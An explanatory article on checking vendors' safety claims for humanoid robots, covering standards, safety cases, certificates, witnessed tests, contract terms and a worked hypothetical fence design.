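Under Chinese law, national standards are either mandatory, with numbers beginning GB, or recommended, with numbers beginning GB/T. Companies may not make, sell or import products that violate a mandatory standard. In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a plan for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The plan organises future work on standards but sets no limits that a robot must meet, so a vendor cannot use it as evidence of safety.

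Recommended standards can become binding in practice. China's Standardization Law requires companies to disclose the number and name of each standard they apply, and their products must meet the technical requirements in those standards. A foreign buyer can ask a Chinese vendor which standards it has declared for a particular humanoid robot and check whether any cover contact with people, falls or the reliability of the protective stop.

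## How a regulator or buyer can check a claim

A declared standard, a CE marking and a report on contact forces each cover only part of what a vendor claims. A regulator or buyer can work through seven steps to check whether this evidence, taken together, supports the whole claim. The first few steps need only a conversation and some documents, and they may answer the question before anyone pays for tests.

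1. Restate the claim with its harm, people, place and foreseeable misuse, and get the vendor to agree to the wording.
2. Decide for each hazard whether the vendor relies on a physical limit, a protective device, a proof, a record or training.
3. Ask what enforces the claim, and whether it would still work if the learned policy gave the worst command the motors can carry out.
4. List the assumptions and name someone to check each one during operation. "Dry floor" means little if nobody has to look for spills.
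5. Ask for evidence that fits. A physical limit calls for measurements with the software limits switched off, and a protective device calls for a failure rate and a list of excluded faults. A proof calls for its model, and a record for its hours and conditions. Evidence about training never supports the word "cannot".
6. Try to break the claim.
7. Agree on what happens after updates.

At step five, vendors often make the mistake of answering a question about one hazard with good evidence about another. For example, a vendor asked about falls might provide a scanner's certificate.

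### Claim, argument and evidence

Vendors can present their answers as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Railways, nuclear plants and medical devices now have safety cases too.

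Suppose the vendor of the example robot claims that its gripper will not crush a worker's hand against the conveyor, and offers a report of 40 force measurements as evidence. To complete the argument, the vendor has to show that testers measured everywhere a hand can get trapped, and that the robot on sale has the same gripper and cannot press harder than the one tested. If the vendor has changed the gripper since the tests, the report is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

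Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims under it are. A vendor might divide injuries into collisions, trapped hands and dropped boxes, and show that it controls all three. This does not prove that the robot is safe, because the list leaves out falls. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for evidence that such lists are complete.

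They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) is the probability if it is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to zero for weak evidence.

Suppose the claim is one injury per million hours and the alternative is ten. The probability of 100,000 hours without an injury is 90% if the claim is true and 37% if the alternative is true, so the measure is 0.42. If the robots spent all those hours behind barriers, a record without injuries is about equally likely under both rates, and the measure is close to zero.

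Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements instead of numbers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers tried such measures on a safety case for an AI model and found the exercise valuable but the results not directly useful.

Hawkins advises vendors to separate three kinds of argument. For the example robot, the vendor would use a risk argument to explain why the robot stops before it reaches a worker. It would use a confidence argument to explain why the stopping measurements are trustworthy, and an operational argument to set out what the customer has to do, such as testing the stop every shift. A buyer can then find its duties without reading hundreds of pages about calibration.

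### UL 4600 and a notation for arguments

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products that requires a safety case. It gives developers long lists of topics that their safety case should address, including reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, but it does not set a maximum stopping distance or contact force. The third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

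A humanoid vendor could use UL 4600, but would have to add many topics. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its concrete example, with no specific attempt to provide extensive lists for other machines. The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says design teams are expected to add topics. For the example robot, those would include balance, grip and what happens when it sits down on something.

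A claim that a product "conforms to UL 4600" is also weaker than it sounds. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a company audits itself and then has an independent assessor review the result. The assessor may be a company employee, although Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, encourages companies to use an outside body. Companies receive no special certificate for complying. A buyer should therefore ask who the assessor was and read the safety case itself.

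Many safety cases use goal structuring notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a tree of labelled boxes. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, maintains the current definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The table shows how GSN's main elements could apply to the example robot.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot does not fall on a worker |
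| Context | What the claim covers | Dry, level floor; boxes of at most 11 kg |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support the goal | Consider each cause of a fall in turn |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Staff clean up spills before the robot walks there |
| Solution | Evidence | Report on 200 stops with a full box |
| Counter goal | A challenge | The robot falls if its main computer freezes |

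The counter goal is part of an extension for recording challenges. The software guide *Dialectic Extension* shows that if a challenge succeeds, the author can mark the affected goal as defeated. If a diagram has no counter goals, nobody may have looked for one.

### Safety cases that confirm what their authors believe

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce.

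The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included a fire near the hot pipe.

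A buyer can look for this fault in an afternoon by asking the vendor for its list of hazards, counting the open ones, and checking who accepted each of the others.

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and that few knew it existed. Workers who clear jams around a humanoid robot may know that boxes often arrive wet or that people take a short cut behind the conveyor. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he recommended calling them "risk cases" and giving front-line staff a major role in them. He also agreed with two safety researchers that the writers of these cases should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". A vendor that starts from "our robot cannot injure anyone" goes against this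 advice.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has criticised safety cases for encouraging people to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the risk of this confirmation bias a credible objection. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without it.

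The proposed remedies require someone to challenge the safety argument. In Hawkins's method, the argument's authors stop after each level to look for challenges, and independent reviewers examine the result. A challenge can show that a claim is false, for example with a video of the robot falling, or that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because the testers used an empty box. Bloomfield and Rushby call both kinds "defeaters" and want the argument's authors to record each one with their response. They also suggest a counter-case, which is a full argument that the system is not safe.

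*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording these doubts. For the example robot, a card might state that the robot cannot sit down if its main computer freezes. It would name the affected claim, the engineer who raised the doubt, the possible injury and the response, such as a barrier. It would also record the residual risk that the robot can still fall on someone inside the barrier. But filling in forms can become routine too, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the analysis can become superficial without a systematic search.

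An opponent of safety cases argues in the mailing-list post *NYTimes* that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and prefers fixed rules based on past accidents. Fixed rules work well for familiar hazards such as trapped fingers, but nobody has decades of accidents with walking robots to base them on. For humanoids, a safety case with a hostile reviewer seems better for now, provided the buyer or regulator picks the reviewer.

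Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months on an outside review of one published safety case. They found that it did not define the severe harm it ruled out, and did not make clear exactly which system it covered or who would use that system. A buyer of two robots cannot afford such a review, but several buyers could share one, or an insurer could commission it.

### Reading a certificate

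A genuine certificate may have little to do with the claim it accompanies. Five questions usually reveal this:

| Question | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The vendor, or a laboratory owned by its supplier | An accredited body with no stake in the sale |
| Which edition of the standard? | ISO 10218 | ISO 10218-1:2025 |
| Component or whole application? | The safety scanner | The robot with its gripper, boxes and work area |
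| Which functions and levels? | "PL d" | Sitting down when a person comes near, PL d |
| Which software? | No version | Version 4.2, with a checksum of the safety settings |

The buyer should also confirm with the issuer that the certificate is still valid and ask for the report behind it, since the conditions of the assessment may appear only there.

Vendors use several phrases that sound alike but describe different amounts of checking. "Designed to meet" a standard describes the maker's intention, and anyone else may not have checked the product. "Audited at one site" means an outsider examined one installation. "Certified" should mean that an outside body has confirmed that a named product meets named requirements.

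All three ideas appear on Agility Robotics' sales page for its robot Digit, *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*. The page describes the robot as "designed to meet widely known safety standards", reports that a testing laboratory approved it on one customer's production line, and invites readers to work with the company deploying "safe, certified fleets".

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an OSHA-recognised laboratory evaluated Digit at an e-commerce warehouse. Such evaluations include on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Agility acknowledges that they are "site-specific", but it also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which is an overstatement because OSHA does not approve products. "Certified fleets" is also an overstatement if it rests on this evaluation, because a robot that passed in one warehouse may encounter a ramp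 or a narrower aisle in the next.

The evaluation is still much better evidence than Agility's own word, because outsiders examined a working robot where a customer used it. But that robot worked behind barriers, so the result is weak evidence about Digit 5. Agility also lists six standards without giving their editions. Two of them, ISO 12100 and ANSI B11.0, mainly describe how to assess and reduce risks, so following them does not establish a particular stopping distance or failure rate.

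Some safety claims are made before a product can be certified. In an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's representative said a robot near people must ensure "that it can't put me in any kind of danger", and said of this problem that "we have solved it". The robot in question was not due until the end of the following year, so no outside body could yet have assessed the finished product.

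### Tests worth watching

A buyer can learn a lot by attending tests and choosing the conditions that day, so that the vendor cannot prepare only for those conditions. The tests should use dummies and measuring devices in place of people. The values in the table are for the example robot.

| Test | What to do | What counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Drive the arm and the box into a sprung measuring device, with every limit that is not a safety function switched off | More than 280 newtons in a free impact with the chest, or too much pressure at a corner |
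| Stopping distance | Trigger the stop at full walking speed, with an 11 kg box and a nearly empty battery | Any stop longer than the vendor assumed |
| Blocked sensor | Cover a camera completely, then cover half of it, then smear it with grease | The robot walks on at full speed |
| Lost communication | Disconnect the network in mid-step, then the wireless stop control | The robot falls, or continues without a working way to stop it |
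| Fall | Cut the power above a crash mat, with a dummy beside the robot | The robot or its box lands farther away than stated, or the robot keeps moving on top of the dummy |

A half-covered camera is often a harder test than a fully covered one, because the software still treats the image as valid. The fall test matters even if the vendor is confident that the robot will keep its balance. If the vendor objects that a fall would damage an expensive robot, the buyer could accept one witnessed fall and recordings of earlier ones, since a company that has developed a walking robot will have plenty.

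Buyers should also time any stop that depends on a person. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics on a handheld control that lets someone stop Digit 5. It is useful because it does not need the robot to detect anyone. But if a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, a robot and a worker approaching each other at a combined three metres per second come 4.5 metres closer before the robot receives the signal.

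Witnessed tests are good at exposing design errors but poor at confirming low failure rates. If 60 stops all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 20 by the rule of three, so the buyer also needs the vendor's failure-rate calculation. The tests can catch a mistyped detection distance, which the calculation doesn't cover.

### What to put in the contract

After delivery, the buyer depends on the vendor for information about a machine that may change every month. Four terms do most of the work:

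- Notice of changes. Before each update, the vendor states what it changes and which earlier evidence still applies. The buyer can delay an update, except one that corrects a known danger.
- Incident data. The vendor reports injuries, falls and missed detections across its whole fleet, together with operating hours. After an incident on its own site, the buyer gets the recordings within a day, before anyone overwrites them.
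- Right to audit. The buyer, or an expert it appoints, may read the safety case and repeat the tests. A confidentiality agreement can protect the vendor's trade secrets.
- Repeat assessment. A new gripper, a heavier load, a different layout or a serious incident triggers a new assessment, and so does a fixed date.

The contract should also specify which results would show that the claim is wrong. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that a safety case for an AI model explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Suppose a vendor claims that its robot misses at most one worker in 100,000 encounters. A site with 20 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year and meet one worker an hour has 80,000 encounters a year, so it should expect at most 0.8 misses. If the claim is true and misses are independent, the chance of three or more is less than 5%. The contract could therefore let the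 buyer stop the robots, without paying for them, after the third miss in a year. Without a consequence like this, a vendor has little reason to report misses.

Where the law provides for permits, a regulator can make terms like those in a buyer's contract a condition of the permit. It can also compare vendors, which a single buyer rarely can do.

### A vendor's claim, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a vendor offers a factory 20 humanoid robots that would work without a fence, carrying boxes of up to 11 kg from a press to a conveyor. Each robot weighs 65 kg and is 1.75 metres tall. The vendor claims in its brochure that the robot "cannot injure a worker". It supplies a PL d certificate for the protective stop, a report on contact forces, a proof about the robot's safety filter and a record of 100,000 hours without an injury.

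The buyer first gets the vendor to restate the claim. They agree on a version that no longer covers visitors: on a dry, level floor, the robot cannot strike, trap or fall on a trained adult, even one who kneels beside it or reaches into its box.

The claim that the robot "cannot" cause harm fails at the second step, because no physical limit prevents the robot from falling, and a fall releases about 570 joules. The vendor is really claiming that its protective devices make injuries rare.

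Next, the buyer asks what enforces this. The certificate covers the safety controller and everything after it, but the request to stop comes from a learned person detector on the main computer. That computer also keeps the robot balanced while it sits down. If the computer freezes, the robot can neither detect the worker nor sit down safely, so the stop is not independent of the main computer.

The vendor assumes that nobody walks faster than 1.6 metres per second, that the robot stops within one second of starting to brake, and that it detects everyone at least 3.85 metres away. The rest of the evidence does not show that people are safe if any of these assumptions is wrong. The force report covers only the arms of a standing robot, the proof takes people's positions from the same detector, and the robots spent all 100,000 hours behind barriers.

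Then the buyer tries to break the claim:

- With a full box, the slowest stop takes 1.5 seconds of braking. The protective separation distance rises from 3.85 to 5 metres, so the robot starts to stop too late.
- The robot misses a dummy kneeling behind a pallet in three of 60 trials. The true rate for such cases could be as high as 12%.
- When a technician switches off the main computer, the robot falls and its box lands 2.3 metres away.

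The vendor could correct the stopping distance by changing a setting, but not the missed detections or the falls, so it agrees to put the robots behind a 2.4-metre fence of solid panels. The buyer then starts the check again with a new claim about people outside the fence.

The fence has to withstand the worst the robot can do. With its software limits off, the robot can walk at up to 2 metres per second. At that speed, the robot and the full box have about 150 joules of kinetic energy. A fall can add as much as 570 joules from the robot and 110 from the box, for a total of 830. The buyer tests the weakest panel and the gate by having a 76 kg weight swung into each from 1.2 metres up, which delivers almost 900 joules. Both hold, and they also hold when the robot pushes against them with full force.

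The fence has two other gaps. The robot's hand can reach 6 metres per second when empty, fast enough to throw a small object 1.8 metres upwards and over the fence, so the buyer covers the cell with fine, strong netting. The conveyor leaves through an opening, which the buyer extends into a tunnel longer than the robot's arm.

A lock keeps the gate shut until every robot inside is powered off. If each robot has its own safety function of this kind, with the highest failure rate PL d allows, the 20 robots together will average one dangerous failure every 12.5 years. Because these failures are rare but possible, workers who enter also have to isolate the robots from their power supply.

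The evidence about the fence still holds after monthly retraining, because a new policy cannot make the robot heavier or its motors stronger. The contract requires a new assessment if the vendor changes the motors, the gripper, the robot's size or weight, or the software that controls the lock.

The new claim does not cover people inside the fence, or someone outside who grabs the blade of a box cutter that the robot placed on the belt. It no longer depends on a dry floor, a working detector or a well-trained policy. The vendor can replace the sentence in its brochure with this one: "While the gate is closed and the fence, netting and tunnel are intact, this robot, carrying a box of at most 11 kg, cannot strike or fall on a person outside its cell."
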